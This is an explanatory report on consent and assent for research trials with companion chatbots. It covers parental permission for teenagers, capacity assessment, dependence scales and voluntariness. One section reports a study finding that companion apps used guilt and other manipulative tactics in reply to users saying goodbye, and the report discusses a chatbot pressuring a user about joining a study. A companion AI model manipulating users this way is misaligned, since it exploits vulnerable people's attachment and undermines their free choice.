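American privacy law already provides some methods for verifying a parent's consent. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments*, a law firm's summary, describes three methods that the Federal Trade Commission has added. A company can ask multiple-choice questions that a child under 13 could not reasonably answer, match a parent's photo identification to an image of the parent's face, or send the parent a text message and follow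 it with a further check. The company must delete the identification and images as soon as the match is complete. According to Koley Jessen's *FTC’s Strengthened Children’s Online Privacy Rules Now in Effect*, companies can now use these methods.

COPPA does not cover the teenagers in the example trial, but researchers could borrow its methods for verifying parental consent. The quiz is the least suitable, since questions that a 12-year-old cannot answer may be easy for a 17-year-old. Matching a face to an identity card is much harder to fool, but it proves only that an adult took part, and that adult could be the teenager's 20-year-old brother rather than a parent.

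An Australian government trial found the same gap in commercial systems. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Part H* (2025) describes a five-step process: identify the parent, link the parent to the right child, obtain informed consent, tell the service, and allow the parent to withdraw consent. Some systems relied mainly on the adult's own declaration of authority. Only two systems supported carers who were not parents, such as foster or kinship carers, and only three let consent expire or be revoked. The evaluators used simulations and demonstrations with no real families, so their results do not show how often a determined teenager could impersonate a parent.

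Researchers also need to check the adults' ages. A 16-year-old who wants to avoid asking a parent could claim to be 18 and apply for one of the 210 adult places in the example trial. Clark's test of chatbots showed that self-declared ages are unreliable. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the most accurate checks may also be the most intrusive, which is a concern when the resulting record shows that someone is emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The researchers should store proof of age separately from study data and delete it once they have confirmed eligibility.

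Recruiting through schools or clinics avoids much of the difficulty, because they already know who a child's parents are. Recruiting parents first and asking them to pass on a link, as Kim and colleagues did, is convenient but misses teenagers whose parents don't know about the companion. For the example trial, adding a short video call to the identity check seems sensible. Staff could speak to the parent and teenager together, then ask the teenager alone whether he really wants to take part. None of this is necessary for a five-minute anonymous survey, because the checks would collect more sensitive information than the survey questions.

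### The example trial at 13, 15 and 17

The table gives a reasonable decision for each age under the American rules, assuming that arms A and B are minimal risk and that the teenager also assents.

| Age | One anonymous survey | Eight weeks of questionnaires, with the companion unchanged | Random assignment to arm A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | One parent's permission | One parent's permission | One parent's permission |
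| 15 | Waiver reasonable | One parent's permission | One parent's permission |
| 17 | Waiver reasonable | One parent's permission, or a waiver with an advocate if asking would be unsafe | One parent's permission |

If the trial includes arm C and the board decides that the pause carries more than minimal risk and offers no direct benefit, both parents must agree, whatever the minor's age, subject to the usual exceptions. The board would first have to find that 46.406 allows the pause, which is doubtful.

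There is always a strong case for requiring a parent's consent at 13. Oregon's board and the Mental Health America trials both set their minimum age at 14, and the JEM evaluation expected parental consent until 16. Staff can still ask the 13-year-old before contacting a parent, so that a child who fears the parent's reaction can withdraw quietly.

A 15-year-old could reasonably answer an anonymous survey about companion chatbots without a parent's permission, if the questions suit the age group and the researchers provide sources of help. For the trial, however, Oregon's conditions would not allow the 15-year-old to consent alone, and neither federal waiver applies, because the researchers can practicably ask a parent and the trial recruits companion users in general.

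Many boards abroad would accept a 17-year-old's own consent for low-risk research. An American board cannot do so just because a participant is nearly an adult, but it can use 46.408(c) to waive parental permission for a defined group, much as Salvador's decision did. The protocol could set up a separate observational group for 17-year-olds who would face abuse or serious conflict if researchers contacted their parents. An independent advocate would talk to each participant in this group before enrolment and throughout the eight weeks, and would help them find a trusted adult.

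Teenagers should not be able to enter arm B through the advocate. That arm may be hardest on those with difficult families, and teenagers who qualify for the waiver are especially likely to be in that position. Observing these teenagers with their companions unchanged avoids that added risk and still lets researchers learn about a group that permission forms would exclude.

Researchers could also use the anonymous survey to estimate how much the parental permission requirement has skewed the trial's sample. If they ask teenagers in both studies the same questions about dependence, loneliness and family relationships, they can compare the 15- to 17-year-olds whose parents signed with survey respondents who didn't need permission. Volunteers for an anonymous survey are not a random sample either, but if the two groups' family relationships differ greatly, the trial's results may not apply to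 teenagers who keep their companion chatbots secret.

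## Obtaining the minor's own agreement

A parent's permission is not enough to enrol a child who can assent. HHS does not consider it assent when a child merely follows an adult's directions without resisting. A 13-year-old who clicks "agree" while her father stands behind her may only be obeying him, and researchers can't tell from the click whether she is.

### What assent requires at different ages

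The American rules set no minimum age for assent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for permission by parents or guardians and for assent by children* (2020), the ethics board considers the children's ages, maturity and psychological state, and can decide for the whole study or child by child. University of Michigan's *Child Assent Guidelines* (2024) add intermediate options: a board could require assent from mature adolescents but not from younger children in the same study, or have someone outside the research team judge which children are capable of assenting. An outside assessor makes sense when the researchers are short of participants.

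Adolescents who understand about as well as adults should get roughly the information an adult consent form contains. For younger children, HHS suggests focusing on what taking part will be like, including how long it lasts and whether it might hurt or be uncomfortable. Before a supervised 20-minute chatbot session, researchers could tell a seven-year-old that she will talk to a computer program, that a grown-up will stay in the room and that she can stop. They don't need to explain details of the study design, such as what a control group is.

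Northwestern University tells researchers to write the form for the youngest person who might join, and to prepare several forms if the age range is wide. One form written for 13-year-olds would probably be suitable for all 300 minors in the example trial. When a Dutch team piloted a competence interview in very simple language, the older children didn't mind it.

A board can dispense with assent on three grounds:

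- the children's capability is so limited that nobody can reasonably consult them;
- the study offers an important direct benefit to their health or well-being that they can get only by taking part;
- the study meets the conditions for waiving an adult's consent.

None of these fits the example trial. Teenagers can discuss a chatbot, no arm has a proven benefit for them, and the researchers already phone the family, so they can easily ask the teenagers for their agreement.

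If a capable child refuses, that refusal normally overrides the parent's permission. A mother who hopes the trial will get her son to stop using his companion chatbot cannot enrol him against his will. Staff can keep his reasons private when they tell her he won't be taking part. The main exception is research that offers the child a direct benefit unavailable elsewhere, such as a trial of an experimental cancer drug. *Helping Them Decide* (Weisleder, 2020), a review of ways to improve assent, cites a critic who thinks adults pay lip service to children's dissent. If a board has decided that a child's refusal won't count, staff should explain the decision to the child rather than pretend to ask for agreement.

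### How the MacCAT-CR measures capacity

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) is a structured interview for adults that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso published in 2001. Researchers have used it mostly with people whose capacity is in doubt, such as those with dementia or schizophrenia. The interviewer explains a study in parts, asks questions about each part and rates the answers. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2012) describes four separate ratings. The questions in the table show how an interviewer might adapt them to arm C.

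| Ability | Score | A question about the two-week pause |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0–6 | What will happen to your companion in weeks four and five? |
| Appreciation | 0–4 | What do you think that would be like for you? |
| Reasoning | 0–8 | What would be better or worse for you if you joined? |
| Expressing a choice | 0–2 | Do you want to take part? |

Studies of adults usually score understanding out of 26 and appreciation out of 6, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. The original tool has no total score or pass mark. A serious weakness in any one ability may lead the assessor to judge that the person cannot consent.

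For children, Hein and colleagues simplified the language and replaced text cards with pictures of unfamiliar procedures. They also added questions about what the child's parents and friends would think of the decision. Those questions would be useful in a study of companion chatbots, where a teenager may be joining to please a parent or hiding their chatbot use from friends.

### The Dutch study of 161 patients

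Hein, Troost and colleagues, in *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* (2014), tested the adapted interview on 161 patients aged 6 to 18 whom hospitals were inviting to join real studies. Experts who knew the four criteria also judged each child's competence, as a standard for comparison. The experts judged 54 children incompetent, compared with 61 based on the interview.

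The interview's accuracy against the experts' judgments was 0.78, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen child the experts judged competent would outscore a randomly chosen child they judged incompetent about 78% of the time. Age predicted the interview's result more accurately, at 0.90. Children were unlikely to be competent below 9.6 years and probably competent above 11.2, and the best single cutoff was 10.4.

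The 90% specificity at 11.2 years means that about 90% of the children whom the interview classed as incompetent were younger than that, not that 90% of older children were competent. The thresholds also predict the interview's classification, which sometimes differed from the experts' judgment, and there is no definitive test of competence to check either against.

A further analysis of the same patients by Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015), *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*, found that age explained about 56% of the variation in competence and intelligence another 13%. Experience of illness added almost nothing. Parents' judgments were more generous than the interview results. Of 60 children who were classed as incompetent based on the interview and whose parents gave an opinion, 33 had parents who thought their child could decide. Staff therefore shouldn't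 accept a parent's assurance that a child understands.

Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* that both child and parent should give full consent from age 12, as Dutch law already requires for research. Each would get a separate information sheet and sign a separate form. This would change the example trial less than it seems, because American researchers also need agreement from both the teenager and a parent.

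The Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine (SAHM), a professional association, chose a slightly higher age. In its April 2025 position paper on health research with young people, it concluded from the current evidence that minors have the capacity to consent to research by 14. When minors consent alone, SAHM wants researchers to ask whether they would like advice from parents or other trusted adults, and to help them get it. The paper cannot change who counts as a child under American law, but it gives a review board good reason to treat a 14-year-old's yes or no as a considered decision.

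### Do the findings apply to a chatbot the child likes?

There appears to be no study of minors' capacity to decide about research on their own companion chatbot. The Dutch patients were deciding about medical studies in hospitals, with clinicians to explain them, and none was considering whether to give up something that felt like a friend.

Some of the evidence probably applies to companion trials. Hein and colleagues found that the risk and complexity of the medical study made no significant difference to competence after they accounted for age and intelligence. The finding about risk is weak, though, because only 16 of the 161 children faced a decision the team classed as high-risk. A companion trial is also simpler to explain than a placebo trial, and teenagers may know the product better than the researchers do.

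Emotion is a more serious difficulty. Hein and colleagues distinguish "cold" decisions, made calmly and with time to think, from "hot" ones, made under strong feeling or pressure. They consider research decisions generally cold, because children get information, hear it again and talk it over with their parents. A teenager invited to join a study at midnight, during an intimate chat with a companion chatbot, has none of these advantages.

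Reasoning and self-control also mature at different ages. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes a study of 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Participants reached adult cognitive ability at about 16, but did not reach psychosocial maturity, which includes impulse control and resistance to peer influence, until their twenties. This is consistent with the Dutch thresholds, since a child can reason well enough to consent before reasoning as well as an adult. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* concludes that children may be competent at 12 in favourable conditions, but that their competence is weaker in some situations because the reward system matures before the control system.

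A 14-year-old can probably understand the sentence "you will not have your companion for two weeks", but it is less certain that he can predict how he will feel on the fourth night. Even if he agrees calmly in week one, he may change his mind by then. Researchers can reduce the influence of emotion on his first decision by explaining the trial in the daytime, outside the app and away from friends, and by waiting at least a day for his answer. They also need to ask him again once he knows what the pause is like.

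A minor needs much less understanding to refuse to join a study than to agree. A teenager who says "no, I'd miss her too much" may have an exaggerated idea of the companion, but has given a good reason not to join. Staff shouldn't treat affection for a chatbot as evidence that a minor isn't competent to refuse.

### What the explanation must cover

The form has to describe all three arms, because participants agree before they know which one they will enter. It should state plainly that the companion may become less affectionate or unavailable, and that neither the teenager nor the parent can choose the arm. Children find chance hard to grasp. In *because I am something special*, Koelch, Singer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 19 German patients aged 7 to 15 about drug trials for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Seventeen understood the procedures and possible side effects well.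 But 13 didn't realise that the main purpose was research and not their own care, and nobody in the placebo trial understood that they had a fifty-fifty chance of getting the placebo. A teenager in the example trial could similarly assume that researchers chose arm C for him because he uses his companion too much.

Teenagers also need to know who will read their chats. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21 donated 253 conversations, with parental consent and youth assent. The researchers read all of them and removed identifying details, then showed eight excerpts to parents and developmental experts in 26 interviews. A 15-year-old who agrees to "research use" may not expect other teenagers' parents to read a conversation. If a team plans to show excerpts to outsiders, it should disclose this in the assent form.

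*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, lists among its risks the privacy of chat logs, discomfort from repeated mood surveys, and the chance of capturing disclosures of distress. Minors therefore need to hear, before they share anything, when researchers will break confidentiality and whom they will tell. A finding on suicidal thoughts cited by Ruiz-Canela and colleagues suggests that some will say less as a result. This makes the data less complete, but a teenager who learns of the exception only after staff have called his parents has good reason to feel deceived.

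The form must also explain that the chatbot is neither a person nor a member of the research team. One line may not be enough, because in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents rated even the chatbot that disclaimed feelings 3.30 out of 5 for human-like qualities, compared with 4.03 for the affectionate one. Practical consequences are probably easier to understand than a statement about what AI is, so the form can explain that telling the companion about a problem does not inform the researchers, and that participants cannot withdraw from the study by telling the companion.

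### Keeping the companion out of recruitment

A teenager who is invited into a study by their companion chatbot may feel that refusing would hurt a friend, although the chatbot is a product whose maker may want the study to succeed. The chatbot may also give made-up answers to questions about risk. Recruiting through the chatbot has these drawbacks although it would be inexpensive and effective, since the chatbot can already reach the people who use it every night and many would say yes.

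Kim and colleagues found that younger adolescents trusted the affectionate chatbot slightly more than older ones did. Adolescents who preferred that chatbot also reported more stress than those who preferred the reserved one (55.8 compared with 51.6, on a scale where 50 is average). The study did not test recruitment, but its results raise some concern that a warm invitation might work best on teenagers who are already under strain.

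A plain notice from the university, sent outside the chat window, avoids most of this. The companion should not remind participants about questionnaires or ask them to stay if they withdraw. Some teenagers will still ask it whether to join. The researchers should test its answers before recruitment and, if the company cooperates, replace them with a fixed reply that directs the user to a member of the research team.

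### Methods that improve understanding

In teach-back, staff ask participants to explain the study in their own words, then correct any misunderstandings. *Changes to the law on consent in South Africa* suggests spoken or written questions about the consent form, confidentiality and the right to withdraw. Staff should ask only a few questions. The MacCAT-CR uses the same technique, and when Koelch and colleagues used it in interviews lasting 35 to 60 minutes, all 19 participants were bored and annoyed by the repeated questions.

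Talking to children without their parents present is one of the better-supported practices. Weisleder describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 64 child–parent pairs to hear about an asthma trial together or apart. The children who heard about it apart asked more questions, were more engaged and remembered more. This supports having staff speak to each teenager alone during the enrolment video call.

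A better format can also improve understanding. In another study Weisleder reviews, an interactive presentation with video clips produced better understanding of two medical scans than an approved assent form or either of two simpler videos. The evidence for comics is weaker. Twenty children aged 7 to 12 mostly rated one comic's clarity "excellent" or "very good", but children can find a comic clear without understanding the study.

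Staged consent divides one large decision into smaller, linked ones. Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015) recommend this in *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children's decision-making competence?*, though they report no trial of it. In the example trial, teenagers could agree to the whole study before random assignment, and those in arm C could confirm at the end of week three that they still accept the pause. Some will decline, which will weaken the comparison, but they had the right to leave anyway, and it is better to lose them before the pause than during it.

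SAHM also recommends designing research with young people. The case for this is mostly common sense, but doing it takes little effort. Five or six teenagers who use companion chatbots could read a draft assent form aloud and mark every sentence they would skip.

### A real form from 2026

Georgia Tech's *Assent Document for Enrolling Minors in a Research Study* invites teenage patients to online workshops to help design a mental health chatbot. Its best passage says that participants can stop at any time and that "nobody will be angry or disappointed" if they do. This reassurance addresses a real fear, as Koelch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which many children expected bad consequences if they asked to stop. However, children in a study of surgical research did not worry about annoying their doctors.

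Much of the rest of the form needs work. Teenagers read that they will get $25 after the study ends and staff have checked the "quality" of the workshops, but later that even those who quit will get a $10 gift card. The $10 may be left over from the university's template, and a teenager can't tell how much money they would lose by quitting. Teenagers are also asked to share their "clinical perspectives" and suggest refinements to "workflows", wording that seems meant for doctors.

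The confidentiality section is the most worrying. It promises that only the parent or guardian will be told that the teenager is taking part, and it omits what staff will do if someone discloses abuse or suicidal plans. Such disclosures could easily happen in workshops about adolescent mental health. Staff may explain the limits of confidentiality aloud, but those limits should also be in the document the teenager keeps.

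### Specimen wording for arm C

The text below is for a 14-year-old who has already agreed to the full study and is at the end of week three, if a board has allowed arm C for minors. A team using the text would have to adapt the privacy paragraph to local law and its data arrangements.

> For the next two weeks, your group will take a break from chatting with its AI companions. A computer chose your group by chance, not because of anything you did. You might hardly notice the break, or you might feel sad, lonely or angry. You can end it whenever you like, without giving a reason, by pressing "Stop" or texting us, and we will turn your companion back on that day. The company that makes it can change it, so we can't promise it will talk the same way as before. Two researchers will read the chats you agreed to share. We won't show them to your parents, your school or the company, but the company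 has its own copy. If we think you or someone else is in serious danger, or that someone is hurting you, we will have to tell people who can help, but we will try to talk to you first. Your companion is a computer program. It isn't a person and it doesn't work for us, so if you have a question or want to leave the study, you can tell the researcher who calls you each week. Your parent said yes to this study, but you can still say no. If you stop, you keep the money you have earned and nobody will be angry with you.

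A researcher then asks three questions aloud, without the parent in the room:

1. What will happen to your companion for the next two weeks, and how could you get it back sooner?
2. Who will read your chats, and when would we have to tell someone else about them?
3. Suppose your companion says you'd be letting everyone down if you left the study. Do you have to stay, and who could you talk to?

Participants can answer in their own words. If an answer is wrong, the researcher explains that part differently and asks again. A participant who still doesn't understand the pause, or thinks they aren't allowed to leave, should not start it. Even if all three answers are right, the researcher still has to ask whether the participant wants to go ahead.

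### Silence, missed sessions and distress

Failing to object is not assent under eCFR's *Definitions*, so it would be odd to treat six weeks of silence as continued agreement. Weisleder cites an argument that children should get regular chances to dissent, because people may not recognise distress until the child experiences it. Young children may also put up with distress to avoid disappointing adults. In the example trial, the weekly call could include a neutral question such as "Do you want to carry on, take a break or stop?"

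A teenager who misses a questionnaire may want to leave the study or may just be busy with exams. After the first missed questionnaire, staff could send a short reminder that makes "I want to stop" as easy to choose as "remind me tomorrow". After a second, someone should call the teenager directly. Asking a parent to make the teenager respond could pressure someone who wants to stop into continuing, though staff may have to contact the parent if they fear for the teenager's safety.

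Arm C needs a stricter rule, because a silent participant there is still going without the companion. If staff can't reach a teenager within, say, two days, they should restore access and stop collecting data until they hear from him. The form should explain this beforehand. A participant who opens a second account during the pause may also be signalling that he wants to stop, and staff should ask him about it before recording it as a breach.

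Staff should interrupt a session if the participant is visibly distressed, whatever the participant says. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a summer camp study in which researchers watched for distress while middle-school pupils tried to spot an AI among the players in a game. Some pupils felt "scared" or "weirded out" when the AI accurately predicted their slang or interests. If a teenager in arm C cries on the weekly call but insists she is fine, staff should offer to end her pause immediately and ask again the next day. Her mother cannot make the decision to continue for her.

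The form should also explain what happens to a participant's data if they leave the study. In the summer-camp study, researchers used a marker to replace messages from pupils without assent or parental consent, which kept the order of the conversation but removed the content. A study of companion chatbots could do the same with chats that a participant withdraws.

Easy withdrawal will probably bias the results from arm C, since the most attached teenagers are likely to leave first, which would make the pause look milder than it is. The researchers should report how many participants left each arm and when, and keep following those who agree to answer questionnaires after their companion returns. If 30 of the 100 minors in arm C end the pause within three days, that is an important finding about the pause.

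## Identifying emotionally dependent users and obtaining their consent

The 300 minors in the example trial can take part only if they agree and a parent gives permission. The 210 adults decide for themselves, but the researchers select them because they are emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot, and may then change that chatbot or take it away for two weeks. Before asking for consent, the researchers need a way to tell who is dependent. The available questionnaires are new, and some count affection as a symptom.

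### Scales and cut-offs

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) identified at least seven questionnaires on problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. The most useful for the example trial is probably the six-item Problematic Use of Conversational AI scale (PUCAI-6). Its items cover preoccupation with the chatbot, loss of control, using it to escape or regulate moods, needing more of it, discomfort without it, and conflict with the rest of life. People rate each item from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals range from 6 to 30.

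Researchers who recruit by total score can miss the answers that matter most. A woman who gives every item a 3 scores 18. A man who gives a 5 to preoccupation, mood and needing more, and a 1 to everything else, also scores 18, even though he can stop when he wants to and his chatbot use doesn't disrupt his life.

No scale seems to have a cut-off that anyone has checked against clinical assessments. The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, proposed a cut-off of 40 for their questionnaire and compared it with clusters of scores among 241 students. The clusters can show that high scorers form a distinct group, but not that anything is wrong with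 them.

There is also doubt about what the questions measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) compares the questions asked in 37 studies with what the researchers said they were measuring. One scale combined difficulty in stopping, regarding ChatGPT as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information, though someone with that last preference may simply find ChatGPT useful.

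Researchers adapted many of these scales from work on social media, smartphones or computers, and one study used items from a fast-food addiction scale. Vasiliu points out that this makes the reasoning circular. If researchers insert the word "chatbot" into a list of addiction symptoms, high scores cannot show that chatbot addiction exists, because the researchers assumed it did when they wrote the questions.

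Asking people whether they feel dependent on chatbots does not reliably identify those who are emotionally dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots every week. The 74 who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales, and their median answer about using chatbots to manage feelings was only 2 out of 5. Participants described dependence mainly as constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks. An advertisement asking "Do you depend on AI?" would therefore recruit many people who rely on it for tasks such as writing emails but have no emotional attachment to it.

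### Six components of addiction in teenagers' posts

Many of the scales draw on the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six-component model of behavioural addiction. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to 318 posts on Reddit's Character.AI forum by users who said they were 13 to 17. The study preceded the larger Reddit study from September 2026, and its ethics board likewise ruled that it was not human-subjects research. The table gives the most common theme under each component.

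| Component | Meaning | Most common theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates thoughts and routines | Feeling attached to the bots | 13.5% |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | Using it to improve mood | 4.1% |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Use that began innocently and grew | 4.1% |
| Withdrawal | Stopping feels bad | Being upset by updates | 6.9% |
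| Conflict | It clashes with other activities, other people or the person's own wishes | Frustration at their own use | 18.9% |
| Relapse | The person goes back after trying to stop | Describing a relapse | 4.7% |

As with the later study, these figures cannot show how common the problem is, because the team searched for words such as "addict", "obsess", "quit" and "unhealthy". Some themes also fit their component loosely, since any customer may dislike an update, and a teenager can be attached to a character without thinking about it all day. Only five posts (1.6%) described lingering thoughts about the bots after quitting, which is closer to the usual meaning of withdrawal.

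Individual posts are more informative than the totals. Teenagers wrote about skipping classes to chat, giving up drawing, and repeatedly deleting the app, then reinstalling it when they felt low. One asked whether spending a lot of time on something was bad if it brought joy. Measuring daily hours would not distinguish that teenager from one who skips classes, but asking about failed attempts to stop and what the person has given up might.

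### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

Heavy use, attachment and dependence can occur in the same person, but none implies the others. A novelist who role-plays with a companion chatbot for four hours a day to develop her characters is a heavy user. A widower who talks to his chatbot for ten minutes each night, and would grieve if it disappeared, is attached. Someone who has tried three times to cut down and is about to lose his job over his chatbot use is dependent.

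Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, found only modest links between dependence and use. Among 687 Chinese college students, scores on their 20-item scale (CAIDS) correlated at 0.36 with how often students used conversational AI and at 0.30 with how long they used it. Frequency of use accounts for about 13% of the variation in scores, and duration for 9%.

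Attachment is easy to mistake for dependence, because people miss what they are attached to. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 emotionally engaged users in China, 33 of whom described negative reactions when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory. They then tested a 20-item inventory (HAABI) on 673 users. It measures separation anxiety as one part of a bond, alongside emotional investment, romantic intimacy and the sense that the relationship is real. They do not assume that a strong bond is harmful.

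Other scales blur the distinction. The seven-item Chatbot Intensity Scale in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) combines daily hours with pride in using chatbots and regret if they disappeared. The "relationship dependency" items of the LLM-D12, reproduced in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), include feeling less alone and finding one's social life more interesting, which most people would call benefits.

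| Scale | What it covers | How to interpret a high score |
|---|---|---|
| PUCAI-6 | Six symptoms adapted from addiction research | Possible dependence, after checking the separate items |
| CAIDS | Loss of control, withdrawal, mood and negative effects | Possible dependence, though not only on companions |
| Chatbot Intensity Scale | Time, routine, pride and regret | Heavy use that the person values |
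| HAABI | Four aspects of an emotional bond | Strong attachment |
| LLM-D12 relationship items | Companionship, private disclosure and social benefits | Attachment, and perhaps benefit |

Confiding in a chatbot is weak evidence of emotional dependence. Under the coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, raters should not infer attachment merely because someone discusses trauma, illness or money troubles. They need further evidence, such as relationship language or emotional dependence on the replies.

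*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated overreliance from harm. The study examined 114 conversations from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. At least one behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but observable harm appeared in only 10.5%. At least five in six conversations with such a behaviour therefore showed no observable harm, even if all the harm occurred in those conversations. The true rate of harm may be higher, since a lost job appears in a transcript only if the user mentions it. Still, a trial that treated a single message suggesting overreliance as evidence of dependence would enrol most companion users as dependent.

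Confusing attached users with dependent ones would also distort decisions about consent. An ethics board might doubt a widower's judgement because he loves his companion chatbot, and overlook a dependent user because she uses hers for only half an hour a day.

### Who can consent for a dependent adult

The Common Rule's examples of vulnerable participants do not include emotionally dependent people, but the list begins with "such as", so a board can treat other groups as vulnerable. The rule requires additional safeguards for vulnerable participants but does not specify them, and no subpart covers emotionally dependent adults as subpart D covers children. Researchers must give every participant enough opportunity to consider the study and must minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence.

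A competent adult consents to research alone. A legally authorised representative can consent on an adult's behalf only if that adult lacks the capacity to decide. State law determines who can be a representative, and where no law addresses the question, the institution's policy on consent outside research applies. If a husband is competent, a wife who worries about his use of a companion chatbot cannot enrol him in a trial or keep him out of it.

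Most of the 210 adults will probably have the capacity to consent, so nobody else can consent for them. If one of them agrees under pressure, a representative's signature does not make the consent valid. The researchers have to remove the pressure or exclude that person from the study.

A representative could in principle consent for an adult who lacks capacity. The example trial probably doesn't need such participants, since arms B and C offer no proven benefit and many people who can consent are dependent on companions. The researchers should exclude anyone who cannot consent.

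### When a companion puts pressure on its user

In the *Hastings Center Report* in 2009, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues Charles Lidz and Robert Klitzman drew on the law of informed consent to describe when a decision is voluntary. They presume that a decision is voluntary unless an intentional and illegitimate influence from outside the person caused it.

On this view, a user's love for a companion chatbot does not make her consent involuntary, because the love is her own. If a researcher threatened to close a user's account unless she joined the study, her consent would clearly be involuntary. It is less clear whether her consent would be voluntary if the chatbot pleaded with her to join.

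*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) tested how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes from a language model playing the user. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint at something the user would miss. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used none. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mainly out of curiosity or anger, not greater enjoyment.

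Suppose a companion chatbot tells a man that it will be lonely if he joins a study that requires a two-week pause from using it. The influence is external, since it comes from a product. It also seems illegitimate, because it makes him feel guilty about loneliness that there is no good reason to think the chatbot feels. Intention is harder to establish. The chatbot may not intend anything, and the company may want only to keep people chatting. But researchers who know that a companion makes such appeals, and leave it free to make them during recruitment, can't claim that the influence is accidental.

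To help judge whether the companion's message caused a participant's decision, someone could ask him what he would have chosen if the companion had said nothing. He may not know, but if he can give a reason of his own, the message is less likely to have caused his decision than if he can only repeat the companion's reason.

De Freitas has since argued that guilt messages work by appealing to people's wish to look after someone in need, as well as to their own need for comfort. He predicts that the messages will work better on people who are more attached. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if he is right, experiments on the general public underestimate the effect on the 210 adults.

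In the example trial, this pressure would mostly discourage people from joining, or push those in arm C to leave. That would harm the data but leave participants no worse off than before. Pressure to join is more dangerous, and more likely to come from the researchers, if they offer something a dependent person badly wants.

### Can people addicted to heroin consent to a heroin trial?

Appelbaum and colleagues' account covers external pressure but leaves open whether a craving can itself undermine consent. Philosophers have debated this question most directly in connection with heroin. From the 1990s, researchers in Switzerland, the Netherlands and later Canada prescribed heroin to people whom other treatments had not helped.

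In 2002 the Canadian philosopher Louis Charland argued in the *American Journal of Bioethics* that nobody should presume people addicted to heroin competent to consent to receiving it in a study. He worried that addiction compels them to seek the drug and distorts the values by which they judge it, so their agreement may reflect the addiction and little else, even if they understand the study.

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in *Bioethics* in 2006 that the desire for a drug is a strong desire for pleasure, like the desire for food or sex, and that nobody has shown it to be irresistible. People often act on strong desires without losing the right to decide. Their case is stronger because many addicted people use less when the price rises or when a clinic rewards them for negative drug tests, and many eventually stop without treatment.

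In a 2008 paper in *Accountability in Research*, Adrian Carter and Wayne Hall accepted that addiction can impair people's choices but denied that it generally removes their ability to consent. They argued that researchers shouldn't seek consent from someone who is intoxicated or in acute withdrawal, but can seek it from the same person once that state has passed.

The evidence on capacity fits this middle position best. In 2016 Inés Morán-Sánchez and colleagues used the MacCAT-CR, the capacity interview that Hein and colleagues adapted for children, with 53 Spanish outpatients who had substance use disorders. They judged that about a third lacked the capacity to consent to research. A board can't ignore a figure that high, but it doesn't justify presuming that all addicted people are incompetent. It also doesn't settle Charland's objection, because the interview measures understanding and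 reasoning, and he was concerned with why people want the drug.

Charland's argument is also too broad. It would rule out consent from a patient with advanced cancer who wants an experimental drug so desperately that she can hardly consider refusing. Boards let such patients consent, and they respond to the desperation by making sure that the trial is reasonable and that the patient understands her alternatives.

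In 2017 Daniel Steel, Kirsten Marchand and Eugenia Oviedo-Joekes, writing about trials of injectable opioids in Vancouver, objected to treating consent purely as a question of the participants' competence when unequal access to the treatment also limited their choices. A person who can get a treatment only by joining a trial has less freedom to refuse, regardless of her competence to consent. Researchers and health services can do something about this problem.

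### How far the heroin comparison applies to companions

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had had romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and participants said the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit. The comparison with heroin trials is closest when a study gives people what they crave, such as a free premium subscription with unlimited messages. A dependent user with little money might accept almost any questionnaire or risk to get one.

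The example trial is different because arm B makes the companion less affectionate and arm C takes it away. A craving for the companion would lead people to refuse, so a dependent man who agrees to risk the pause has shown that his attachment does not wholly control him. But if he has tried to quit and failed, he may mistake the trial for treatment, even though he has only a one-in-three chance of entering arm C and nobody has shown that a pause helps.

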